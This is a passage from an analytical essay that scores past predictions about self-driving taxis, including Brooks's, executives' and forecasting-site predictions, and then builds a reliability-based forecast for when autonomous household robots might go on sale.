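| Carlos Ghosn, Renault-Nissan | A driverless car | 2025 | No |
| Morgan Stanley | Self-driving cars throughout the market | 2026 | No |

A longer list gives the same result. Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, revisits 20 forecasts that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late. That is a terrible record, even allowing for his strict standard and for the sample, which is not random because he uses the list to illustrate hype.

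However, most of these executives were predicting what their own companies would do. A 2016 forecast that at least one company would be running driverless taxis in an American city by 2021 would have been right, because Waymo was. The executives' dates were roughly right for the industry leader, but nearly all of them wrongly expected their own companies to be in the lead or close behind.

They also stood to gain investment, recruits or a higher share price by predicting an early date. With a different audience, a forecaster can gain from predicting a late one. In 2014 Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, wanted to reassure the company's drivers, and wrote that he would see them "in the year 2035". When Lyft filed to sell shares to the public in 2019, it moved its target for giving most of its rides in self-driving cars from 2021 to 2029. Companies can be sued over what they tell investors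 in such a filing, which probably encourages caution.

Promises with very short deadlines failed too. Brooks recounts that in October 2025 Musk said Tesla would have 500 taxis in Austin by the end of the year. By November the plan was to double a fleet of about 30. Musk had also wanted to open the service in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025, but Brooks found it in none of them at year's end.

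Not every insider was too hopeful. In 2017 Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said that nobody in the car or computer industries was close to Level 5, a car that can drive anywhere a typical human can. As of 2026, nobody sells such a car.

### Brooks's predictions of 2018

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he promised to score every year until 2050. He wrote that his predictions about driverless cars concerned "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year.

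The last two columns of the table score his main taxi predictions assuming that a service still counts as driverless if remote staff sometimes advise its cars.

| Prediction, shortened | No earlier than | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 or 2022 | Phoenix, 2020 | One or two years too late |
| Such services in ten major cities, over larger areas, with cars that have drivers at other times | 2025 | Waymo passed ten metropolitan areas in 2026, without the dual use | Correct |
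| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 15 metropolitan areas in December 2026 | Probably correct |
| Driverless taxis in one major city that pick up and drop off anywhere | 2032 | San Francisco, 2024 | Eight years too late |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Not yet | Open |

The uncertainty about the first date comes from Brooks's own site, which has 2022 in the original post and 2021 in the later scorecards.

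Brooks scores himself more generously. In January 2026 he concluded that his predictions had held up "pretty well" and that overall he had been a little too optimistic. He acknowledges that Waymo has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels" like the one he expected in 2032 at the earliest. But he puts such cases in a category called "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he predicted but aren't what everyone had been promised.

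Brooks's reason is that people help the cars. In his July 2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he counts remote advisers, agents who talk to passengers, and gig workers who deal with physical problems. Waymo pays the gig workers about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

Brooks's best evidence is a power cut that darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a person to confirm first. The company said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stopped Waymos blocked junctions. Brooks guesses that about 1,000 cars were on the road. If so, each met about seven dark signals on average. That would not be hard for a human driver, but one remote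 worker may have to answer requests from many cars at once.

The remote helpers matter, and they cost money. But Brooks is wrong to argue that they put the service below Level 4, because SAE International's definitions allow remote advice.

### Is his scoring fair?

A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event comes sooner. If a service opens in 2030, "no earlier than 2019" and "no earlier than 2029" are both correct, although a reader in 2018 would have learned almost nothing from the first. A forecaster could therefore get a perfect record by always choosing early dates.

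In a 2018 post, Brooks forecast that self-driving taxis that go anywhere would arrive in 2032. That was a bold claim when executives were promising 2020 and 2021, but the service reached San Francisco in about 2024, eight years earlier than he forecast. A forecast of 2021 would have been off by only about three years. The later argument that the San Francisco service doesn't count is not convincing, because the post defines the service by its pick-up and drop-off points and contains no rule against remote staff.

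He has also applied the rule unevenly. In July 2026 he relaxed it for the 50-city prediction, so that services with remote staff would count, and then declared the prediction correct 18 months early. If he applied the relaxed rule to the other predictions, he would have to mark the 2032 date wrong, and probably the earliest one too.

Calling the 50-city prediction early was also slightly risky. Brooks reasoned that Waymo would have ten cities by the end of 2026 and could not grow fivefold in a year. Waymo already operates in 15 metropolitan areas, and several of those contain more than one of the hundred biggest cities. The Phoenix area, for example, also includes Mesa and Chandler. Fifty by the end of 2027 still looks unlikely, but whether Waymo reaches it depends partly on what counts as a city.

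Brooks has a better defence of his forecasts than pointing to the remote staff. He said at the start that he was predicting sustainable businesses, and it is not clear that Waymo is one yet. By that standard, none of his dates for self-driving taxis has failed, but he would then have to stop counting Waymo's growth as evidence for or against his forecasts until the company makes money.

He predicted that a major city would ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area no earlier than 2027 and no later than 2031. He now says that the later date is in "grave danger" because no city has seriously considered the idea. Although he was too pessimistic about the taxis, he overestimated how far cities would rebuild themselves around them.

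### Crowds and small print

Forecasting websites avoid some of these problems because they set the question and the deadline in advance, and most of their users don't work for the companies. Good Judgment Open and Metaculus both collect probabilities from volunteers and combine them.

*Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, 2018) reports on a tournament that included eight questions about automated vehicles. On six of them, the crowd leaned towards rapid progress for the first half of the period, but five of the eight resolved against rapid progress. The table has two questions from that tournament and four from Metaculus: zavaindar (2015), *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?*; Metaculus' *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed*; Barnett (2020), *Longbets series*; and Metaculus' *will an ordinary person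 be able to take a self-driving taxi* (2022).

| Question, shortened | Forecasters | Crowd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous cars by 2018? | 198 | 35% | No |
| Will General Motors test a self-driving car in New York City before April 2018? | 409 | 70% at first, near 0% at the end | No |
| Will Waymo open a driverless service to the public before July 2018? | 370 | 75% at first, 15% at the end | Yes |
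| When will Level 3 (eyes-off) cars be commercially available? | 245 | October 2022 | April 2021 |
| Driverless cars commercially available in Las Vegas by 27 May 2024? | 126 | 1% at the end | No |
| A self-driving taxi from Oakland to San Francisco in the rush hour on 1 January 2024? | 107 | 1% at the end | No |

The General Motors question shows how a company's optimism can influence forecasters who have nothing to gain. The forecasters began at 70%, largely because the company had announced the tests and seemed committed to them. They lowered the figure as the deadline approached and no tests took place.

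The organisers decided in March 2018 that the answer on Waymo was "yes", although the Phoenix service did not open to the public until 2020. The rules counted rides for members of Waymo's Early Rider programme and allowed an employee in the car, but not in the driver's seat. The crowd's forecast stood at 15% at the time of the decision.

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is

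(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. The crowd's 15% scored (0.15 − 1)² = 0.72, which is dreadful. If the question had required a service that anyone could use with no employee on board, the answer would have been no, and the same 15% would have scored 0.02. The forecasters had a sound view of Waymo's progress and lost on the definition.

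The Oakland question is much better written because it specifies the passenger, route, time of day and date, which leaves little to argue about. Waymo's driverless cars still cannot make that trip in December 2026, because the bridge carries an interstate highway and California has banned them from freeways.

Still, the two forecasts of 1% deserve little credit, because they were the crowd's last before the deadline, when it was clear that no such service was about to open. One opened in Las Vegas 16 months later, in September 2025, when Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, began carrying the public. Metaculus users then gave an 85% chance that driverless cars would be commercially available there by May 2029. Their remaining doubt may have been partly about whether Zoox's free rides counted as commercial.

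A single result also cannot show whether the 35% forecast for 2018 was bad, because events with a 35% chance do not happen about two times in three.

### Forecasts that are still open

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, is the largest recent expert survey to ask about robotaxis. Its 339 experts come from universities, companies and policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). One question asked them what percentage of American ride-hailing trips Level 4 or 5 vehicles would provide in 2027 and in 2030. The organisers gave them a baseline of 0.27% for the last quarter of 2024.

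The median expert expected 20% in 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the experts' median for 2027 as 7.3%. It also reports that Dan Mayland, one of the study's authors and a "superforecaster" (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments), expected 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030.

Mayland assumed that the share would double every year, which would take it from 0.27% to 2.2% after three years and 17.3% after six. To reach the experts' figure of 7.3% by 2027, the share would have to triple every year. After that, it would need to grow by only about 40% a year to reach 20%.

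The size of Waymo's fleet already allows a rough check of the forecasts. Goldman Sachs forecasts about 35,000 American robotaxis in 2030, with about 8% of the ride-hailing market, or roughly 4,400 cars for each percentage point. Waymo recalled 4,488 cars in November 2026, so it probably has about 1% of the market, close to the 1.1% that Mayland's doubling rule gives for 2026. Robotaxis would have to increase their share about sevenfold in 2027 to reach the experts' figure, and Waymo's cars were off the freeways at the end of 2026.

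The same experts were much too cautious about what AI could do in mathematics. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, was a score of 75% by 2030. Models reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Mayland suspects that the panel expected progress in AI to carry over quickly to cars on the road. In his view, technology can improve faster than it can be put to use, because a taxi company has to build cars and satisfy regulators one city at a time.

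McKinsey's *Where to next?* reports that industry leaders in its latest survey expected self-driving vehicles later than those surveyed in 2023 did. The expected date moved from 2029 to 2030 for large-scale robotaxi service worldwide, from 2031 to 2032 for viable driverless trucks, and from 2030 to 2032 for city trials of driverless private cars. If the surveys were about two years apart, the expected wait shortened by about a year for robotaxis and trucks but did not shorten for private cars.

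Aurora's plan to have 30,000 driverless trucks by 2030 looks ambitious, since Goldman Sachs has forecast about 25,000 for the whole American industry.

Other long-range forecasts have shrunk or look hopeless. Quartz cites a prediction by the research firm IHS Markit that 21 million vehicles capable of full autonomy would be sold in 2035. IHS Markit later became part of S&P Global, and S&P Global Mobility's *Autonomous Vehicle Reality Check* (2023) predicts that fewer than 6% of light vehicles sold in 2035 will have any Level 4 ability, even just for parking. With worldwide sales of about 90 million, that is at most 5.4 million vehicles, about a quarter of the earlier figure.

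METRO Magazine's *25% of miles driven in U.S. could be in shared self-driving e-cars* (2017) reports a forecast for 2030. A quarter of American driving is about 800 billion miles a year. By June 2026, Waymo had covered 271 million driverless miles in total, a distance the cars in the forecast would cover in about three hours.

Some open forecasts will also be hard to judge because their wording is vague. The programmers Jeff Atwood and John Carmack have bet $10,000, for charity, on whether Level 5 cars will be "commercially available for passenger use in major cities" by 1 January 2030. Atwood, who is betting against it, announced the terms in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* on his blog, codinghorror. A taxi that works only in major cities is Level 4 and should not count, but if Waymo operates in fifty cities by then, the two may still disagree about who won.

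### Where the pessimists were wrong

The crowd on Metaculus expected eyes-off cars in October 2022, but the site resolved the question as April 2021, a month after Honda launched its Legend. The crowd had put three quarters of its probability on later dates. The early date may have been a surprise because a company can reach a milestone sooner by narrowing what it sells, and Honda offered only a hundred leased cars that drove themselves in traffic jams.

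Brooks made a more recent mistake about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was "years away from any realistic deployment" of a taxi with no steering wheel, and that he would not be surprised if it never happened. Tesla launched such a taxi, the Cybercab, in Austin before the end of November. Brooks should have said in January what would count as a realistic deployment, because he could now reply that a small service under federal investigation is not one.

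Todd Jochem, who made the American drive with Pomerleau, told Lindahl in March 2026 that five years earlier he would never have let a car drive itself in a city, because he "knew all the hard problems that had to be solved". He has since changed his mind. Waymo was already carrying members of the public around Phoenix in 2021.

Jochem's list of problems was probably accurate, but Waymo could open its service without solving them all. It chose cities with good weather, mapped them in detail, stayed off the freeways and hired people to help when a car got stuck. Experts who know the unsolved problems can easily overlook how many of them a company can avoid.

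Jochem says watching the cars work changed his mind. He now considers them about as good as human drivers in the cities where they operate, and "certainly not a lot worse". He may still be too pessimistic, since Waymo's cars have had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places.

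## What do the gaps imply for forecasts about today's robots?

A robot that does ordinary household chores without help could plausibly go on sale any time from the early 2030s to the mid-2040s. The long wait for self-driving cars is a reason to doubt the early dates, but it does not justify adding thirty years to the date of every new demonstration. The biggest unknown is how fast the robots' reliability is improving, about which their makers publish very little.

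### What robots can do in late 2026

Most of the excitement is about humanoid robots, which have two arms and usually two legs. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 of them in 2025 but that only a few thousand are doing useful work. Most of the others provide entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment blog's tally of company filings and announcements. By comparison, factories worldwide use five million ordinary industrial robots.

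Figure, a Californian company, published the year's most informative demonstration in September. Its humanoids tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, and they completed 56% of the trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Figure had trained the robots on these tasks elsewhere. It also scored its own trials, but a published failure rate gives outsiders more information than a promotional video does.

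Other home robots depend on remote control. The American company 1X is taking orders for a humanoid called NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month, and says US deliveries will start in 2026. NEO is supposed to do basic chores by itself. For anything harder, the owner books a session with a 1X employee, who sees through the robot's cameras and controls it with a virtual-reality headset.

In an early press test, the robot NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that a person controlled it throughout, so those problems came from the robot's body and its remote controls, and better AI would not have fixed all of them.

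Robots do a narrower range of tasks in paid work. Since June 2024, a two-legged robot called Digit has carried plastic crates (totes) at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. Digit's maker, Agility Robotics (2026), reports more than 100,000 totes moved. If that figure is up to date, the whole site, where Agility lists three robots, averages about 120 a day. Agility also reports 98% accuracy "while on-task". If that means one tote in fifty goes wrong, the site would have two or three failures a day. Agility does not publish how often a person has to help.

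The business is tiny so far. Da Costa reports in *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street* that Agility had revenue of about $1.78 million in 2025, 64% of it from parties connected to the company, and lost $138.1 million. TechSpot wrote that Agility had deployed hundreds of Digit robots, but Nexithon Technologies found fewer than ten at each named customer.

GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, says the company has not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. Even so, GXO is putting Digit into two more warehouses in 2027. It has also signed a provisional agreement with another maker, Apptronik, for up to 1,000 robots over four years. That agreement is subject to successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

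A company can already rent a humanoid robot to move crates, but nobody yet sells one that can run a household without its maker's staff on call.

### The argument for a long wait

Rodney Brooks makes the best-known argument for patience, though his predictions about driverless taxis were too pessimistic in one important case. In August 2026 he distinguished four time scales and argued that people forecast badly when they confuse them.

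| Stage | How long it takes, according to Brooks | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Research, up to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes far longer | Neural networks, from a model of neurons in 1943 to the breakthrough of 2012 |
| Hype | Months | "AI agents", absent from San Francisco's bus adverts in mid-2025 and all over them a year later |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Unix, begun in 1969. Microsoft adopted its free descendant, Linux, in 2012 |
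| Change to the whole economy | More than 50 years of use at scale | Electricity in homes, shipping containers |

Brooks thinks robot hands are still at the research stage. A computer-controlled arm was stacking blocks in 1961, and the most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that companies are collecting the wrong data. They mostly train robots on videos of people using their hands, but videos record nothing from the about 17,000 touch sensors in the hairless skin of a human hand.

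In one experiment he cites, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and took about four times as long.

He also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. Most systems learn to turn current sensor readings directly into the next movement, while people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

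The match experiment also supports the opposite view, since the woman did light the match. A robot that took four times as long as a person to put away the dishes would still be useful if it worked overnight. Some chores also need little sense of touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that a robot can fold towels with a simple pinch grip, a camera and a precision of one to three centimetres.

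The equipment is improving too. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes new hands for NEO that sense touch and control force, but the robot does not yet operate reliably enough on its own to make full use of them.

Brooks predicts that until at least 2036 the dexterity of robots in use will be "pathetic compared to human hands", though he expects it may improve markedly. A robot with poor hands could still sell well. The disagreement is about whether buyers need a machine that can do everything a person can, as some makers promise, or only one that handles a list of chores.

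Brooks's next premise is that publicity makes products look closer than they are. At the start of 2026 he noted that companies showed videos of robots handling objects by themselves, but used remote control in every live demonstration. Some builders agree with him. Kaan Dogrusoz, whose company makes laundry-folding robots for laundromats, compares two-legged humanoids to Apple's Newton, a hand-held computer of the 1990s that failed years before smartphones succeeded.

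However, hype is weak evidence in either direction, because a field can be overhyped and still progress quickly. Paying customers and published failure rates are better evidence. Brooks also discloses that he has a stake. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why they should fund those when humanoids are coming.

Some of his objections have also dated quickly. In January 2026 he listed the humanoids' weaknesses, including a battery life of minutes and the inability to recharge. By September Agility had announced Digit 5, which is meant to run for 90 minutes and then recharge itself in nine minutes. The company has built only about ten of them.

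One chief executive has predicted that 10% of American households will have a humanoid robot by 2030, which would mean about 13 million robots. Brooks's example of astonishingly fast growth is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total number of launches grew by 38% a year for eight years. At that rate, a fleet of 20,000 robots would take about 20 years to reach 13 million. Even if the fleet tripled every year, it would take about six years.

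Brooks is persuasive here, but this premise concerns mass adoption. Neither it nor his estimate of fifty years for economic change can be used to predict when the first household robot will go on sale. Robot vacuum cleaners reached the shops quickly, but most homes still don't have one.

Two-legged robots balance by driving their legs with powerful motors, and when one falls, its metal limbs can move fast enough to injure someone. Larger robots are much more dangerous. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its mass rises eightfold, and Brooks concludes that the energy involved also rises eightfold. In a simple fall, the energy rises sixteenfold, because the body also drops from twice the height. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot.

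Industrial robots have a red button that cuts the power, but cutting the power to a balancing robot can make it fall on someone. Brooks doesn't expect regulators to allow such machines among people until engineers invent a safer kind of leg.

Makers have several ways to reduce the harm a falling robot can do, such as making it lighter. NEO is 168 cm tall but weighs only 30 kg. If each robot's centre of mass is halfway up, a simple fall releases about 250 joules for NEO and about 480 for Tesla's 57 kg Optimus. But as Brooks points out, a light robot cannot support an elderly person who needs help to stand.

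Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* describes another approach, in which the robot detects people nearby and moves away, stops or sits down. A household robot could also have wheels, and Brooks expects most "humanoids" to have them within fifteen years. His argument about falling is therefore strong against today's designs but much weaker against household robots in general.

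When a reader suggested that technologies now spread faster, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. J. R. Ortt's data on products invented up to 1998 partly supports him, since it contains no proof that the lags were shortening. But the same reply in 2024 would have led to very bad forecasts about AI and mathematics.

### The argument for a shorter wait

The teams of 1995 had to work out in advance what a road looked like. Today's robots learn from examples, and much of what they learn on one task helps with others. Figure tested this by training two versions of its model the same way, except that only one first learned from a large collection of data on human behaviour. That version completed 56% of the trials in unfamiliar homes, and the other completed 9%. If more data of this kind keeps helping, engineers won't have to solve each chore separately.

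Robot developers also have far more money. Investors put roughly $5 billion into humanoid start-ups in 2025 alone, according to a McKinsey partner quoted by TechSpot, while PROMETHEUS had about €750 million for seven years. General Motors' failure with Cruise shows that money doesn't guarantee success, but developers can now buy things that were not for sale in 1995, especially fast processors.

It can also buy experience. Car companies could record millions of people driving, but hardly anyone does housework by controlling a robot, so robot makers have to create most of their own data. 1X (2026) says it took orders for more than 10,000 NEOs in five days, though the deposit is only $200 and refundable. If 10,000 of them each worked an hour a day, they would log 3.65 million hours a year, compared with the roughly 65,000 hours that all of Agility's Digits together have logged so far.

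Household robots' failures are usually cheap. Suppose a robot does 20 small chores a day, fails at one in a hundred, and breaks a $5 plate each time. The owner loses a plate every five days, or $365 a year, which is annoying but bearable for someone who already pays $499 a month for the robot. If Waymo's taxis crashed on one ride in a hundred, they would crash about 5,000 times a week.

Some household failures are serious, however. In *Beyond the CES hype*, Corso (2026), a robotics professor at the University of Michigan, lists a burner left on, a missed pill and a fall in the shower, and argues that home robots must work safely 99.999% of the time. Corso also expects more surprises in homes than on roads, because every building and every family is different.

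Robot makers should start with chores where little can go wrong. 1X has blocked NEO from cooking at first, just as Waymo stayed off freeways. Corso recommends a similar approach and points out that car makers added one ability at a time.

Lower stakes also make testing much quicker. By the rule of three, showing that a robot needs help less than once in 380 hours takes about 1,140 hours of operation without a failure. A hundred robots can do that in half a day, whereas a hundred cars would need 12.5 years to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers.

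Remote helpers are another advantage, because a confused robot, unlike a car at 100 km/h, can usually stop and wait for help. But that help can be expensive. If a robot works two hours a day and remote staff earn $20 an hour, having a person control it half the time adds $600 a month in wages, more than NEO's subscription. If it needs help only 10% of the time, the wages fall to $120. Remote control lets a company start selling early, but the business works only if the robot soon learns to do most of the work alone.

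A robot that a person steers through the difficult parts of a task is not autonomous, just as a car that relies on a remote driver is not driverless. Anyone who predicts "household robots by 2028" should state whether remote-controlled robots count.

AI may also shorten the research. AI systems can already do long programming tasks, so they can write control software and test it on simulated robots around the clock. This helps less with motion that simulations model inaccurately, such as how a wet glass slips or a sheet bunches up, which engineers still have to test with real objects.

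### Does the underestimation of AI apply to robots?

Almost everyone who made forecasts about AI over the past 18 months underestimated its progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and that AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be too slow. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem.

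Company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would arrive within six months took six to eighteen months. Car executives did far worse, missing nearly all their dates.

Short-range forecasts were more accurate than Todd's title suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for 2025 was close on most tests. On the FrontierMath problems, forecasters expected a score of 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The worst misses were in longer-range forecasts, and forecasts about household robots have to be longer-range too.

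Todd's evidence comes from benchmarks, mathematics and company revenue, not robots. There are good reasons to expect slower progress with robots. A computer can check a mathematical proof automatically, so a model can practise on millions of problems. A robot learning to make real beds can't practise nearly as often, because each attempt takes too long.

The best direct comparison comes from METR, a research group that measures what AI can do. Its main measure is the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the horizon was doubling every two to six months in mathematics, science questions and programming, but about every 20 months for Tesla's supervised self-driving system.

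The Tesla figure is rough because it depends on owners who chose to record their drives and may have used the system mainly where they expected it to work. But this selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. METR also found no area where progress was clearly slower than exponential, so driving was still improving, though slowly.

Robot prices will probably fall more slowly than computer prices did. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's argument that a machine that lifts real loads can't keep shrinking as a chip can. Brooks thinks robots might shrink to a quarter of their current size, and so perhaps to a quarter of the price. That would cut NEO's price from $20,000 to $5,000, and mass production could lower it further.

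In factories, cheaper robots would reduce the cost of deployment only modestly. According to the same McKinsey partner, only about $20 of every $100 a company spends on deploying a robot goes to the machine, and much of the rest goes to safety equipment. A robot at a quarter of the price would reduce the total from $100 to $85.

Todd's finding therefore applies only partly to robots. It is a good reason to expect faster progress in recognising objects and planning what to do with them, which are mostly software problems. It gives little evidence about how quickly hands, safety approval or factories will progress. Todd notes that even for AI, forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and GDP so far.

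### A worked forecast

A useful forecast starts with a precise event. The event here is the first sale to the public of a robot, with legs or wheels, that can tidy rooms, fold laundry and make beds in a home it has never been in. It must work without anyone controlling it remotely and, if used for an hour a day, need human help about once a year. The numbers below are illustrative, and readers can replace them with their own.

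Figure's robots failed in 44% of trials. If each trial took ten minutes, which is a guess, a robot today can work for an average of about 23 minutes (10 ÷ 0.44) before it needs help. The target is one failure a year, or about 380 working hours between failures. That is about 1,000 times as long, and reaching it takes about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

The whole forecast is then

years = *d* × log₂(*R* / *P*) + *C* + *M*

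where *P* is the present time between interventions, *R* is the required time, *d* is the number of years it takes to double, *C* is the time for safety certification and *M* is the time to set up manufacturing.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 10 | 10 |
| Time per doubling | 6 months | 18 months |
| Years to reach the required reliability | 5 | 15 |
| Years for certification | 1 | 2 |
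| Years for manufacturing | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 19 |
| First sale, counting from late 2026 | 2033 | 2045 |

The forecasts depend most on the doubling time, which several real cases help to set. METR (2026) calculates that AI's time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so the fast case assumes that robots will improve slightly faster than that. The slow case assumes a doubling time slightly shorter than Tesla's 20 months.

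Self-driving cars improved even more slowly over the long run. The distance between failures rose about a thousandfold from VaMP in 1995 to Waymo's test cars in 2017, or ten doublings in 22 years, one every 26 months. At that pace, the household robot would arrive after 2048. Waymo's figure quadrupled from 2015 to 2016, a doubling every six months, but grew by only about a tenth the next year. Forecasters should not assume that a robot company will sustain the pace of its best year.

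Certification may be quick once rules exist. Honda launched an eyes-off car eleven months after the relevant rules took effect, and Mercedes-Benz won approval for one in the same amount of time. But the first international safety standard for robots that balance as they move is still in development. Manufacturing may be less of an obstacle, since 1X says its factory can already make 10,000 robots a year. Companies can also work on certification and manufacturing while they improve reliability, which would shorten the total time.

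The choice of target also makes a large difference. If buyers would accept a robot that needs help once a month, the required time falls to about 30 hours. Reaching that takes between six and seven doublings, which saves about two years in the fast case and between five and six in the slow one. A company that reaches the market early will probably do so by finding customers who tolerate more failures.

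### What weight should self-driving cars get?

The calculation above uses only facts about the robot itself. A forecaster should compare the result with how long similar products took. Self-driving cars are one example from that group, or reference class.

The earlier comparison gave rough gaps of 3 years for warehouse robots, 5 for robot vacuum cleaners, 10 for camera drones and 15 for surgical robots, with a median of 7.5 years. Adding self-driving cars raises the median to 10, whether their gap is 14 years, for demonstrations and products that match closely, or 30, for the American drive and the freeway taxi. The mean depends more on that choice. It is 9.4 years with the shorter gap and 12.6 with the longer one.

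A ten-year gap after Figure's trials of September 2026 would end in 2036. The average gap of 12.5 years that Ortt and Egyedi found for 50 high-tech products would end in 2039. Both dates fall within the range of the worked forecast, which is mildly reassuring, but five hand-picked robots can't support a precise estimate.

The choice of starting point can distort this comparison, just as it can distort the history of cars. Researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo built a humanoid in the early 1970s, so the wait for a household humanoid has lasted more than fifty years if counted from then. Figure's trials are a better starting point because they involved the chores a household robot would need to do, in unfamiliar homes.

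These averages include only products that eventually succeeded. A forecaster should therefore leave some probability, perhaps 10% or 20%, that nobody ever sells a robot that fits the description. People might, for example, prefer several cheap machines that each do one job.

Self-driving cars deserve more weight when the new robot shares the features that made them slow.

| Feature | Points to a shorter gap | Points to a longer gap |
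|---|---|---|
| Typical failure | Breaks a plate | Injures a person |
| When confused | Can stop and wait | Must keep moving or balancing |
| Surroundings | One building, arranged for the robot | Any home or street |
| Handling | Solid objects in plain view | Soft, hidden or fragile objects |
| Human help | Occasional remote advice | Constant remote control |
| Safety rules | Already in force | Still being written |

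A tote-carrying robot in a fenced-off part of a warehouse has most of the features in the middle column, and companies are already paying for it. A robot that tidies a living room has only some of them, since its failures do little harm but every home is different.

A robot that helps a frail person out of bed has nearly everything in the right-hand column. It must be strong enough to hold the person, which makes it heavy, and it cannot stop halfway through a lift. A gap of thirty years is a reasonable comparison for it. Advertisements that show the same humanoid folding towels and caring for a grandparent combine two very different forecasts.

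New measurements would improve the estimate for household chores faster than more historical comparisons would. Figure could repeat its trials in September 2027 with the same chores in 30 new homes. If the time between failures doubles every six months, the robots should complete about 89% of the trials, up from 56%. If it doubles every eighteen months, they should complete about 72%.
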